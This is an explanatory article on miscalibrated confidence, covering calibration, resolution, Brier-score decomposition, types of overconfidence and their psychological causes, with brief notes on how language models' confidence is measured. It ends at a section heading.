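# Miscalibrated confidence: why people who sound equally sure when right and wrong are hard to rely on

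## What it means for confidence to match accuracy

Miscalibrated confidence is a mismatch between how sure people are of their answers and how often those answers are right. Meteorologists encountered the problem early. In 1906, W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, urged weather forecasters to attach a number to every prediction (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976, *Calibration of Probabilities*). Psychologists later developed their own measures, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now apply much the same ones to machines.

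Suppose a colleague answers questions about tax rules in the same firm tone every time and is right four times in five. People who work with her for long enough can learn how often she is right, but her manner doesn't show them which answers are wrong. They can either trust everything she says and act on her mistakes, or doubt everything and waste a lot of sound advice. A colleague who knows no more than she does but hesitates over the weak answers is far easier to work with.

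Confidence can fail to match accuracy in two ways. A person can be too sure on average, and a listener who knows this can discount what the person says. A person can also be no less sure when wrong than when right. Discounting doesn't fix this, because it lowers the listener's trust in right and wrong answers alike. Many people have both faults, but either can occur alone.

### Felt and stated confidence

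Felt confidence is how likely a person privately thinks their answer is to be right. Stated confidence, the only kind listeners can observe, is how sure the person says or shows they are, in numbers ("80%"), words ("I'm fairly sure") or manner.

The confidence people express can differ from the confidence they feel. A politician with doubts about a policy may defend it with great conviction, while an employee who is certain that the manager is wrong may raise the point tentatively. *Private–public mappings in human prefrontal cortex* (Bang, Ershadmanesh and colleagues, 2020) gives these two examples and reproduces the effect in the laboratory. Its 28 participants judged whether a field of dots was moving left or right, then reported their confidence on a six-point scale. Each participant was paired with a simulated partner, and whichever of the two reported more confidence decided for the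 pair. The partners were as accurate as the participant but differed in how confident they usually were, so the participant earned most by matching the partner's level. For the same strength of motion, participants reported more confidence when paired with a more confident partner, which shows that reported confidence can depend on the listener as well as the evidence.

Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, measure people and large language models, the AI systems that generate text, on the same scales. A model's closest equivalent to felt confidence is the probability it assigns to each possible answer, and its stated confidence is the percentage or wording in its reply. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) defines two gaps between the model's internal confidence and the human reader's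 impression. The "calibration gap" is the difference in how well each matches the model's accuracy. The "discrimination gap" is the difference in how well each separates likely right answers from likely wrong ones. When the discrimination gap is wide, the model's internal confidence contains usable information about which answers are weak, but the reader never receives it.

### Calibration and resolution

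Calibration is the match between how confident a source is and how often it is right. Of the claims that a well-calibrated source makes with 80% confidence, 80% are true, and the same holds at every other confidence level it uses. Resolution is how far confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and it is zero when the source is equally sure of both. Psychologists often call resolution "metacognitive sensitivity" or "discrimination", and meteorologists call calibration "reliability", which has a broader meaning in ordinary English.

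A source can have either property without the other. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine someone who is 100% sure of every right answer and 99% sure of every wrong one. This person is very overconfident about the wrong answers, but the numbers separate right from wrong perfectly, and anyone who noticed the pattern would discard the answers given at 99%. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, describe a weather forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every day. If it rains on 30% of days, the forecast is always 30%. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated but useless to anyone who already knows the local climate.

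Four imaginary advisers make the difference easier to measure. Each answers the same 100 questions and gets 80 right.

- Adviser A says "80%" every time.
- Adviser B says "95%" every time.
- Adviser C says "95%" on 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and "57.5%" on the other 40, of which 23 are right.
- Adviser D sorts the answers into the same two piles as C but says "99%" on the 60 and "85%" on the 40.

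A calibration curve shows how closely a source's stated confidence matches its accuracy. To draw one, an experimenter collects many answers with their stated confidence, groups those with the same or similar confidence, and calculates the share of right answers in each group. The experimenter then plots each group as a point, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical. If calibration is perfect, every point falls on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

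Adviser A has one point on the diagonal, at 80% confidence and 80% accuracy. Adviser B has one point well below it, at 95% confidence and 80% accuracy. C has two points, both on the diagonal and far apart. D's two points are at the same heights as C's but farther right. The one at 99% confidence is a little below the diagonal, and the one at 85% is far below it. Distance from the diagonal shows calibration, and vertical distance between points shows resolution. A point far from the rest means little if it represents only a couple of answers.

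Real forecasters have shown the same pattern as D. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), the meteorologist Glenn Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts. It rained about half the time when the forecaster had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, and 7% of the time when the forecaster had put it below 20%. The probabilities were too high, but it did rain more often when they were higher. Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale.

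A match on average is weaker than calibration in this sense. In an example from *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, someone who correctly guesses that they got 75% of a memory test right counts as calibrated. But a person could say "100%" on half the questions and "60%" on the other half, and be right on 80% of each. Their average confidence would match their accuracy, though neither stated level would. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, calls a match on average calibration "in the large" and a match at each confidence level calibration "in the small". A listener who has to decide about one answer needs calibration in the small.

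### Three things called overconfidence

Overconfidence is more confidence than accuracy justifies, but researchers have used the word for three different things. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy distinguish them with examples from a ten-question quiz. A student who thinks he got five right, but got three, overestimates his own performance. This is called overestimation. A student who believes her score was the best in the class, when half the class beat her, shows overplacement, which means ranking herself too high relative to others. Overprecision is being too certain that a belief or estimate is correct. If 100 students are all at least 90% sure that they scored below five, and 20 of them scored above five, they are overprecise, even though those who were wrong underestimated their scores.

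Researchers usually test for overprecision by asking people for a range that they are 90% sure contains a certain figure, such as the length of the Nile. Moore and Healy report that such ranges contain the true figure less than half the time.

About 64% of the empirical studies they found were about overestimation, 31% about overprecision and 5% about overplacement. But most of the overestimation studies asked people how sure they were of each answer separately, and on a question with two options this mixes overestimation with overprecision. For example, adviser B expects 95 right answers and gets 80, which is overestimation, but each "95%" is also too certain a belief about one answer, which is overprecision. We can't separate the two using B's numbers. Whether B also overplaces depends on how B expects to compare with the other advisers, who all scored the same.

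Steyvers and Peters point out that apparent over- or underconfidence can be the best policy, given what a person stands to gain or lose by being confidently wrong. It still counts as miscalibration, because calibration measures how closely stated confidence matches outcomes, whatever the reason for a mismatch.

More important for a listener, all three kinds concern the level of confidence, not whether it drops when the answer is wrong. A study can show beyond doubt that people are overconfident without showing whether their confidence is useful. Yates complained in 1982 that research typically emphasised calibration, perhaps at the expense of more important aspects of forecasting, and the complaint seems fair.

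### Scoring the four advisers

The standard overall score comes from Brier's 1950 article. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. (Brier's original version added up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" and so ran from 0 to 2, double the modern figure.)

Each of adviser A's 80 right answers has a gap of 0.2, or 0.04 when squared, and each of the 20 wrong answers has a gap of 0.8, or 0.64 when squared. The average squared gap is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.160. The same calculation gives 0.1825 for B, about 0.126 for C and about 0.157 for D.

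Those totals are hard to interpret until one splits them up. Suppose an adviser attaches the same probability *x* to a group of answers, and a share *a* of the group is right. The average squared gap in the group is

*a*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *a*)*x*² = (*x* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*).

The term (*x* − *a*)² is the penalty for a wrong label, and it is zero when the label equals the true share. Advisers who believe that their chance of being right is *a* can therefore expect the lowest score by stating *a*, so honesty is their best strategy, as Brier wanted from a scoring system. The term *a*(1 − *a*) remains even when the label is right. It is largest when half the answers in a group are right, and zero when all are right or all are wrong, so an adviser reduces it by separating right answers from wrong ones.

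The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the version that most researchers use in 1973. Write *p* for the share of right answers overall, and average over all the groups:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + *p*(1 − *p*).

Calibration error is the average of (*x* − *a*)², weighted by group size. Resolution is the average of (*a* − *p*)², weighted the same way, and measures how far the groups differ from the overall record. The last term depends only on the share of answers that were right, and is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for all four advisers.

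A and B each put all their answers in a single group, which has the same accuracy as the whole, so their resolution is zero. A's label is right, so its score is 0.160. B's label is off by 0.15, which adds 0.15² = 0.0225. C's labels are both right, and its resolution of 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.80)² + 0.4 × (0.575 − 0.80)² = 0.03375 lowers the score to 0.12625. D sorts the answers exactly as C does, so it has the same resolution, but its inaccurate labels add 0.6 × (0.99 − 0.95)² + 0.4 × (0.85 − 0.575)² = 0.03121. Nearly all of that comes from saying "85%" about answers that are right only 57.5% of the time.

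| Adviser | Average confidence | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| B | 95% | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.1825 | 0.50 |
| C | 80% | 0 | 0.0338 | 0.126 | 0.78 |
| D | 93.4% | 0.0312 | 0.0338 | 0.157 | 0.78 |

The last column gives the AUC ("area under the curve"), a measure of resolution that ignores the labels. It is the chance that a random right answer carried more confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. With 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, there are 1,600 pairs. For C, the right answer carried more confidence in 57 × 17 = 969 pairs, the two tied in 562, and the wrong answer carried more in 69. Counting half the ties gives (969 + 281) / 1,600, or about 0.78. For A and B every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5, which means no resolution.

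D's AUC equals C's because AUC depends only on how confidence ranks the answers. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the measure as "invariant to the absolute values of confidence scores". Murphy's resolution doesn't depend on whether accuracy rises or falls with confidence. Yates gives the example of an analyst who states a probability with an even number of tenths (such as 0.2 or 0.4) for every day the stock market will rise and an odd number (such as 0.1 or 0.3) for every other day. This absurd scheme has perfect resolution. An adviser who was regularly surer of wrong answers than right ones could also have high resolution in Murphy's sense, but would have an AUC below 0.5.

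Language models can also have D's profile. Steyvers and Peters show that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, had an AUC of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions and that its confidence was higher than its accuracy.

None of these figures allows a fair comparison between people who answered different questions. Yates imagines two diagnosticians, one with a Brier score of 0.13 and the other with 0.23, where lower is better. The second is more skilful but had a harder caseload, since 45% of their patients had the disease, against 10% of the first's. Subtracting *p*(1 − *p*), which depends only on the proportion of patients with the disease and which neither diagnostician controls, leaves 0.04 for the first and −0.0175 for the second.

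The AUC has a similar weakness, because confidence separates right from wrong answers more easily on easy tasks. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the extreme case of someone who is guessing between two options. The right answers are luck, so nothing distinguishes them from the wrong ones, and resolution has to be zero however self-aware the person is. To allow for this, psychologists calculate how much evidence an ideal judge would need to produce the observed confidence ratings (meta-d′) and divide it by the evidence the person's answers show they had (d′). A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings used all the available evidence, and 0.7 means that 30% of it was lost. Servajean and Servajean computed this ratio for three recent language models, including GPT-5, on three simple two-choice tasks, and every value was between 0.5 and 1.

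### What a listener can repair

Advisers A and D have almost the same Brier score, 0.160 and 0.157, despite very different patterns of confidence. A is perfectly calibrated, but A's confidence gives no indication of which 20 answers are wrong. D's confidence does help identify wrong answers, even though it is too high by more than 13 points on average.

A listener who has kept a record of D's answers can correct D's stated confidence by treating "99%" as 95% and "85%" as 57.5%. These substitutions make D equivalent to C and lower the score from 0.157 to 0.126. Treating B's "95%" as 80% likewise makes B equivalent to A. This method can't improve A's score, because A's one label is already correct.

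*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that both of Murphy's terms are differences between Brier scores. Calibration error is how much a source's score would improve if its numbers were relabelled. For D, that is 0.157 − 0.126, or about 0.031. Resolution is how much better the relabelled source scores than one that always states the overall rate, as A does. For D, that is 0.160 − 0.126, or about 0.034.

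The asymmetry is general. Zhu and Ebert, who specialize in forecast verification, write that statistical correction after the fact can in principle always fix calibration but cannot improve resolution. In a related result, DeGroot and Fienberg call one well-calibrated forecaster "at least as refined" as another if the first's predictions can be converted into the second's, with some randomization where necessary. Anyone can convert C's answers into A's by replacing both of C's numbers with "80%", but converting A's into C's requires outside information about which answers should get which number.

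Fleming and Lau give an example in which the labels do even more harm. A quiz-taker gets 60% of the answers right, and says "90%" whenever she is right and "80%" whenever she is wrong. Her Brier score is 0.262, worse than the 0.24 she would get by saying "60%" every time. Yet anyone who knew what her two numbers meant could pick out all her mistakes. Judged by her Brier score alone, she would seem a worse source than someone whose confidence carries no information.

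A flat discount is not enough to correct D's confidence. Subtracting 13.4 points from every figure makes D's average confidence match D's accuracy, but it leaves figures of 85.6% and 71.6%, and the score only falls to about 0.140. Each confidence level needs its own correction, or at least a rule fitted to the whole curve, such as the straight line that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe for recalibrating an assessor from outside. Either approach requires a record of checked answers and a source who keeps using the numbers in the same way.

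A is still of some use. A newcomer who doesn't know how good A is learns something from the first "80%", and Yates observes that naming an overall rate correctly takes real background knowledge. A banker could do it for loan defaults, but most people could not. After that first "80%", though, the newcomer learns nothing more from hearing it again.

Even C's confidence only partly separates right answers from wrong ones. Three of the answers that C marks "95%" are wrong, and more than half of those marked "57.5%" are right. C's resolution is 0.034, only about a fifth of the 0.16 that perfect sorting would give. Someone who relies on C still makes mistakes, but has a fair idea of where most of them will be.

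### Why one confident mistake proves nothing

One confident error does not show that a person is miscalibrated. A well-calibrated person who says "95%" will be wrong once in twenty such claims, and C's three errors among 60 are exactly as many as C's stated probabilities imply. Lichtenstein and colleagues likewise say that when a claim given a probability of 0.7 turns out false, this does not by itself invalidate the judgment. But if a judge gave 0.7 to 10,000 independent claims and only 25 came true, the judge would plainly be miscalibrated.

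Between those extremes, the evidence builds up slowly. D said "99%" sixty times and was wrong three times. If the questions were independent, a source that was right 99% of the time when it said "99%" would get three or more wrong in about one in 45 such runs. This is reason to suspect that D is overconfident, but not enough to conclude it. The choice of questions also matters. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn about "deceptive" items that most people get wrong, such as whether potatoes come from Ireland or Bolivia. A few of these in a short quiz will make almost anyone look overconfident.

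Measuring resolution takes at least as much data, because it requires comparing right answers with wrong ones, and a good source produces few wrong ones. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, used large sets of two-choice judgments to test 17 measures of how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Rahnev computed each measure from a person's odd-numbered answers and again from their even-numbered answers, then compared the two results. They correlated at 0.86 on average with 100 answers, but at only 0.42 with 50. Rahnev treats 100 answers per person as a rough minimum for comparing individuals.

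Few people collect 100 checked answers from a colleague, let alone a confidence level for each. They usually have only a general impression, or the person's own overall rating. Fleming and Lau show why that isn't enough. Suppose someone rates their memory at eight out of ten and then does badly on a memory test. They may have been reluctant to give a low rating, or they may be unable to tell a good memory from a bad one, and a single rating fits both explanations equally well.

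## How people come to feel sure, and why the feeling can miss errors

People can't observe their own accuracy while they answer a question. They infer it from what comes to mind, and a mistake can get through each step of that inference without lowering their confidence.

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, asked volunteers questions such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. In their account, a person searches memory until one answer seems better, then reviews the evidence and forms a feeling of confidence, which the experimenter asks for as a number. Someone might dimly recall a painting of Sabine women and Roman soldiers and choose "Rome", so they already favour that answer when they judge how sure they are.

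How sure people feel depends partly on what they remember and partly on how easily they remember it. Koriat (2012) contrasts accounts based on the content of people's knowledge and beliefs with other approaches, in which the ease of answering can serve as a cue. Ease is a sensible cue because people usually recall well-learned facts faster than they work out guesses. But a wrong answer that someone has heard many times also comes to mind quickly.

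Agreement among memories is another cue. *The Self-Consistency Theory of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat and Adiv, 2015) proposes that a person draws a few considerations from memory, picks the answer that most of them favour, and feels surer the more they agree, much as a pollster is surer of a result when the sample is lopsided. But several memories may come from the same mistaken source, so they can agree and all be wrong.

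### Reasons for and against

Koriat and his co-authors suspected that people review evidence one-sidedly. In their first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions in the ordinary way, then ten more after writing down every reason they could find for and against each option. On the ordinary questions they were 72.0% confident on average and got 62.9% right. When they listed reasons, confidence fell to 69.7% and accuracy rose to 66.9%, so the gap between the two shrank from 9.1 points to 2.8.

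Resolution doubled from 0.009 to 0.018 on Murphy's measure, but the change was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that listing reasons brought people's level of confidence closer to their accuracy, but not whether it made them better at spotting their mistakes.

Everyone listed reasons in the second half, so practice or extra effort might explain the improvement. A second experiment, with 200 volunteers, tested this. After choosing an answer, some people wrote one reason supporting it, some one reason against it, and some one of each. Writing a supporting reason changed almost nothing, presumably because people think of those reasons anyway. Writing a contradicting reason cut the calibration error from 0.015 to 0.009. Writing one of each had no reliable effect, which surprised the researchers. They noticed that people who wrote both often gave an objection that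 only qualified the supporting reason. People also found objections hard to produce. Of the 66 people asked for contradicting reasons, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting ones.

The bias in the first experiment lay in how people weighed objections. Participants rated each reason's strength from 1 to 7, and Koriat and colleagues compared the ratings with confidence. The strength of the first reason for the chosen answer correlated with confidence at 0.66, while the strength of the first reason against it correlated at −0.02. People were no less sure of an answer when they had just written down a strong objection to it than when the objection was weak. Having to look for objections seems to have lowered their confidence generally, without helping them decide which answers to doubt. If so, it reduces average overconfidence, much of which a listener could have corrected by discounting how sure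 people said they were.

More information can make people more overconfident, because it gives them more material to support their answer. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, describes a 1965 experiment in which Stuart Oskamp gave people a case study in four parts. Their confidence rose with each part they read, while their accuracy hardly changed. By the end, more than 90% of them were overconfident.

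### Allowing for one's own errors

Confidence also affects how much room people leave for error. People travelling to an airport leave earlier if they think the journey time varies more. Suppose journey times follow a bell curve and a traveller accepts being late once in 20 trips. If the traveller thinks the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 10 minutes, they will allow about 16 minutes more than the average journey time. If it is actually 20 minutes, they will be late about one time in five.

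Mannes and Moore (2013), in *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, measured overprecision without asking about confidence directly. Participants estimated the high temperature in their own city on past dates and earned lottery tickets for good estimates. Correct guesses always earned a ticket. In some rounds, near misses in either direction did too. In others, only slight overestimates or only slight underestimates did, so participants could improve their chances by aiming high or low. They moved their estimates in the right direction, but not far enough given how inaccurate those estimates were. More confident participants adjusted less.

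Feedback reduced overconfidence only a little. *I know I'm right* (Curry, 2013) quotes an article in which Mannes and Moore explain that people who received no feedback were the most confident and the most overprecise. People who were told accurately after each estimate how far off they had been still allowed too little for error in the next one. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors*, the bias disappeared only when the researchers exaggerated people's errors by a factor of 2.5.

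### How noise weakens resolution

Signal detection theory explains more exactly why confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones, and why it often does so poorly. When a person judges which of two lines is longer, the brain registers the difference as a signal that varies randomly from one look to the next. If signals that favour the right answer count as positive, the person answers correctly whenever the signal is above zero, and is more confident the farther it is from zero in either direction.

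Most errors in this model happen when noise pushes a weak signal just past zero, so they come with low confidence. If the person is right 80% of the time and confidence follows the signal exactly, the AUC is about 0.76, where 0.5 means no resolution. The strength of the signal is enough to give this much resolution, without any separate knowledge of the errors.

Further noise can affect confidence after the person has chosen. Attention may wander, the memory of the lines may fade, or the person may use the rating scale erratically. If this noise is as large as the noise in the original signal, the AUC falls to about 0.65. If it is twice as large, the AUC falls to about 0.58. Accuracy is still 80%, because the person answered before the extra noise, but their confidence can give almost no indication of which answers are weak.

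Harder questions have a similar effect. When the signal is so weak that the person is right only 60% of the time, the AUC is about 0.58 even if confidence follows the signal exactly. Baranski and Petrusic (1994) observed this drop in *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*. Ten graduate students compared how far two short lines lay from a central marker. In the easiest pairs one distance was 10% greater than the other, and in the hardest about 3%. Resolution fell as the distances became more alike and when the students had to hurry.

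The students could also report confidence below 50%, meaning that they thought they had just answered wrongly. They did so on about 10% of trials, and these reports were accurate. The simple model can't produce this result, because a person whose only signal favours an answer has no reason to think it wrong. After responding, the person must get more evidence or notice a slip of the finger.

In another experiment with difficult comparisons, Baranski and Petrusic told people after every trial whether they had been right. Resolution, which is how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, improved, but calibration didn't. Better resolution is more useful to a listener than better calibration.

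### Errors that feel like knowledge

In the noise model, errors feel uncertain because they come from weak signals. But a false belief can produce a strong signal for the wrong answer, so the error feels certain. Someone who has always believed that Sydney is the capital of Australia recalls "Sydney" at once, along with plenty of memories that fit.

A few such beliefs can make confidence a much worse guide to which answers are right. Suppose a person's signals are typically one and a half times as strong as their noise and always point the right way. The person gets 93% of answers right, and the AUC is about 0.90. Then suppose that 20 questions in every 100 involve a false belief, so that an equally strong signal points the wrong way. The person gets about 24 wrong, and about 19 of those errors feel exactly as certain as the right answers. The AUC falls to about 0.58. Removing noise from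 the confidence judgment would not fix these errors, because the person is already reading the signal correctly.

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, give a similar account of certainty. If someone remembers that Heidelberg has between 100,000 and 200,000 inhabitants and Bonn more than 290,000, they answer that Bonn is larger and say they are 100% sure. Memory sometimes fails, so some of the answers people are sure of are wrong.

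According to the theory, people who can't remember the figures rely on a cue, such as whether a city has a team in Germany's top football league. In what was then West Germany, when only one of two large cities had a team, that city was the larger one 91% of the time. Someone who has learned this pattern from experience will choose the city with the team, be 91% confident, and be perfectly calibrated. But they will be just as confident in the 9% of cases where that answer is wrong, because the cue doesn't identify the exceptions. Confidence can still vary between cues, since some are more reliable than others, but the resolution among answers based on the same cue is zero.

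### Hard questions and trick questions

Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and others established in the 1970s that people's confidence on general-knowledge quizzes usually exceeds their accuracy. In typical results summarized by Koriat and colleagues, people were right about 60% of the time when they were 70% confident, and about 75% of the time when they were 90% confident. In a 1977 study by Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Lichtenstein, people were wrong on about 20% of the answers they called absolutely certain, and were willing to bet money on those answers. Accuracy did rise with confidence, so these people had some resolution. Egan (2024) found a similar overall gap in a representative UK sample of 2,024 adults, who were 83% confident on average and got 68% of 30 true-or-false questions right.

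The gap between confidence and accuracy depends heavily on difficulty. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported in 1977 that people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. Baranski and Petrusic also found it in judgments of distance, so it isn't limited to general knowledge.

But some of this pattern would appear even if people judged their own knowledge perfectly. Some studies had found people underconfident and others had found them overconfident. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) shows that random error can produce both results from the same data.

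Suppose a person gives 300 answers, of which 100 have a 60% chance of being right, 100 have a 75% chance and 100 have a 90% chance. The person privately knows these chances, but reports the right one only 60% of the time and each of the other two 20% of the time. The 100 answers labelled "90%" then include 60 with a true chance of 90%, 20 with 75% and 20 with 60%. About 81 of them are right, which looks like overconfidence. But if we start from the answers whose true chance is 90%, their average label is also 81%, which looks like underconfidence. Both results are examples of regression to the mean. When two measures are imperfectly related, cases that are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other.

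The objection is correct about the person's private judgment, but it does not help a listener, who hears only the stated percentage. When this person says "90%", they are right 81% of the time, whatever the cause. The random error also cuts Murphy's measure of resolution from 0.015 to 0.0024, so most of the useful information never reaches the listener.

Average confidence still matches accuracy in that example, at 75%, but it may not on hard questions. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, point out that the usual scale for a two-option question runs from 50% to 100%. A person who is purely guessing should say "50%" every time, so any error in reporting confidence can only make it too high. On questions that everyone knows, the right response is 100%, so any error can only make it too low. Luck adds to the effect because overconfidence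 is measured as confidence minus accuracy. A person who gets unlucky questions will have low accuracy and, for that reason alone, high measured overconfidence.

Juslin and colleagues corrected their own laboratory's data for both problems. Before correction, measured overconfidence fell by 0.63 points for every extra point of accuracy. After correction, it fell by 0.20 points, with a margin of error of 0.27, so the hard-easy effect may have been zero.

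People can also seem overconfident because of how the questions were chosen. Suppose they are asked which of two German cities is larger, and they pick the one with a top-league football team. This cue is right for 91% of the city pairs it applies to, but a quiz-setter who prefers surprising pairs might choose eleven where it works and nine where it fails. People who are rightly 91% confident in the cue would then get 55% right. Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that people judge their knowledge well when the questions are a fair sample of a familiar environment, such as all German cities above a certain size.

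Juslin and colleagues tested whether the way questions are chosen affects overconfidence by reviewing 95 sets of results from selected questions and 35 from questions drawn at random from a defined group. Average confidence was 73% in both. Accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence was nine points and one point respectively. Critics had argued that the random questions were easier. Among sets with the same accuracy, about 65%, overconfidence was ten points for selected questions and five for random ones. Selection therefore matters apart from difficulty, but choosing questions at random doesn't remove all the overconfidence on hard ones. Juslin and colleagues think the artefacts of scale and luck account for much of the rest.

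Together these objections seriously weaken the claim that people are overconfident about general knowledge by some fixed amount, but they may not explain every gap between confidence and accuracy. The line that Juslin and colleagues fitted to selected questions predicts about seven points of overconfidence at Egan's 68% accuracy. Egan found 15, although a single set of 30 questions could easily be unusual.

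These objections weaken the experiments on contradicting reasons less. Koriat and colleagues used equally difficult questions and the same scale with and without the reasons, so trick questions and scale limits would affect both conditions. If listing reasons had helped by making people's ratings less erratic, listing supporting reasons should have helped too, but it didn't.

### Judging oneself and others

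Moore and Healy's model explains how people can overestimate their score on a quiz and still think they did worse than others. In the model, people combine what they expected before the quiz with a gut feeling about how it went. Because the gut feeling is imprecise, a sensible person moves their estimate only part of the way from the expectation towards it. They move their estimate of other people's scores less, since the feeling may partly reflect their own luck or skill and not the difficulty of the quiz.

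In symbols, let *vS* be the variance in difficulty between quizzes, *vL* the variance between people on the same quiz, and *vE* the variance of the error in the gut feeling. If *m* is the score a person expected beforehand and *y* is the score suggested by the gut feeling, the best estimates are

own score = *m* + (*y* − *m*)(*vS* + *vL*)/(*vS* + *vL* + *vE*),

another person's score = *m* + (*y* − *m*)*vS*/(*vS* + *vL* + *vE*).

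(Moore and Healy's article prints the second weighting for a person's own score. That must be a slip, because a gut feeling with no error should replace the earlier expectation completely.)

People can misjudge their scores without being vain or careless. Suppose they expect to score 5 on a ten-question quiz, *vS* is 6 and the other two variances are 2 each. They should then move 80% of the way from 5 towards their gut feeling when estimating their own score, and 60% of the way when estimating other people's. If the quiz is very hard and everyone scores 1, the gut feeling will also be 1 on average. People will estimate 1.8 for themselves and 2.6 for others, so they will overestimate their own score and wrongly think they did worse than the rest. If the quiz is easy and everyone scores 9, they will estimate 8.2 for themselves and 7.4 for others, so they will underestimate their own score and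 wrongly think they did better than the rest.

Moore and Healy tested the model with 82 participants, who each took 18 ten-question quizzes. After each quiz, before seeing the answers, participants estimated the probability of every possible score for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. The results followed the predicted pattern.

| Quizzes | Actual score | Estimated own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
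|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

Overplacement here means that people believe they beat the other person by more than they did. The errors did not shrink steadily over the 18 rounds, as one would expect if they came from reasonable guesses based on poor information.

Overprecision, however, appeared at every level of difficulty. When participants were about 90% confident that a score fell within a range, it did so only 73% of the time. That figure was 55% before people took a quiz and about 86% just afterwards, so better information reduced overprecision but did not eliminate it. The model does little to explain why this happens.

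Part of the overprecision in other studies may come from how researchers ask their questions. Mandelkern and a co-author argue that asking for a range encourages people to be informative, so they give a narrow one and sacrifice some accuracy. But Moore and Healy asked for the probability of each score instead of a range, and Mannes and Moore inferred people's certainty from their estimates. Both studies still found overprecision, which makes it the best supported of the three kinds of overconfidence.

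Moore and Healy's participants were too sure on average, but their confidence was still useful because they tended to be less sure when they were further from the truth. Just after a quiz, the width of the range they gave for their own score correlated at 0.54 with how far off their estimate was.

The dispute over the Dunning-Kruger effect involves the same problem of regression. In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that the people who did worst on tests overrated themselves most. Their explanation, according to Mind Hacks' *Why the stupid think they're smart*, is that doing a task and judging how well one did it take the same skills, so poor performers lack both abilities. But if everyone's self-estimate is imprecise, the lowest scorers will overrate themselves on average and the highest will underrate themselves, even when both groups judge themselves equally well. In the example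 above, the person who scored 1 estimated 1.8 and the person who scored 9 estimated 8.2.

Kruger and Dunning trained poor performers in logical reasoning, and the training improved their self-assessments. This is better evidence than the basic pattern, and it suggests that skill affects self-judgment. That explanation is compatible with regression, because people who know less may also have a vaguer sense of how they did, which produces more regression. Either way, the effect concerns people's ratings of their overall performance. Someone in the bottom quarter may badly overrate their total score and still hesitate over the answers they got wrong.

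## Whether miscalibrated confidence is a stable trait

Many people know someone who seems too sure of everything. If some people are overconfident in general, a listener who has learned how much to discount their claims on one subject could discount their claims on other subjects by the same amount.

People could differ consistently in confidence without differing in overconfidence, or the reverse. A surgeon may be surer than a student in every discussion of anatomy simply because she knows more. People may also differ in resolution, which is how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Psychologists have good evidence that a person's level of confidence is fairly stable. They disagree about whether overconfidence is stable, and they have found only limited stability in resolution.

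### Levels of confidence

A person's average confidence doesn't take long to measure. In *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias*, 3,388 people rated their confidence in 100 judgments each. The averages from two halves of each person's ratings correlated at 0.90 with 40 ratings and at 0.97 with all 100. In *Large-scale experimental investigation of the reliability of confidence measures*, Bouleau, Lebreton and Jacquemet (2025) repeatedly resampled data from 103 studies with about 6,000 participants. Estimates of a person's average confidence stopped improving much after about 50 answers and were more stable than estimates of accuracy.

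Agreement within one sitting doesn't show that someone will be as confident next week or on another subject, and Bouleau and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound. But confidence is also stable from day to day. In data that Rahnev analysed, 70 people made 500 two-choice judgments on each of six days, and their average confidence on one day had a correlation of more than 0.86 with their average on another. Confidence also carries over between tasks, according to Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), who write in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* that earlier research had found consistent biases in people's judgments across tasks.

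Some of this consistency may come from how people use rating scales. Someone who avoids the ends of a scale will look moderately confident about everything, however confident they feel.

### Overconfidence across tasks

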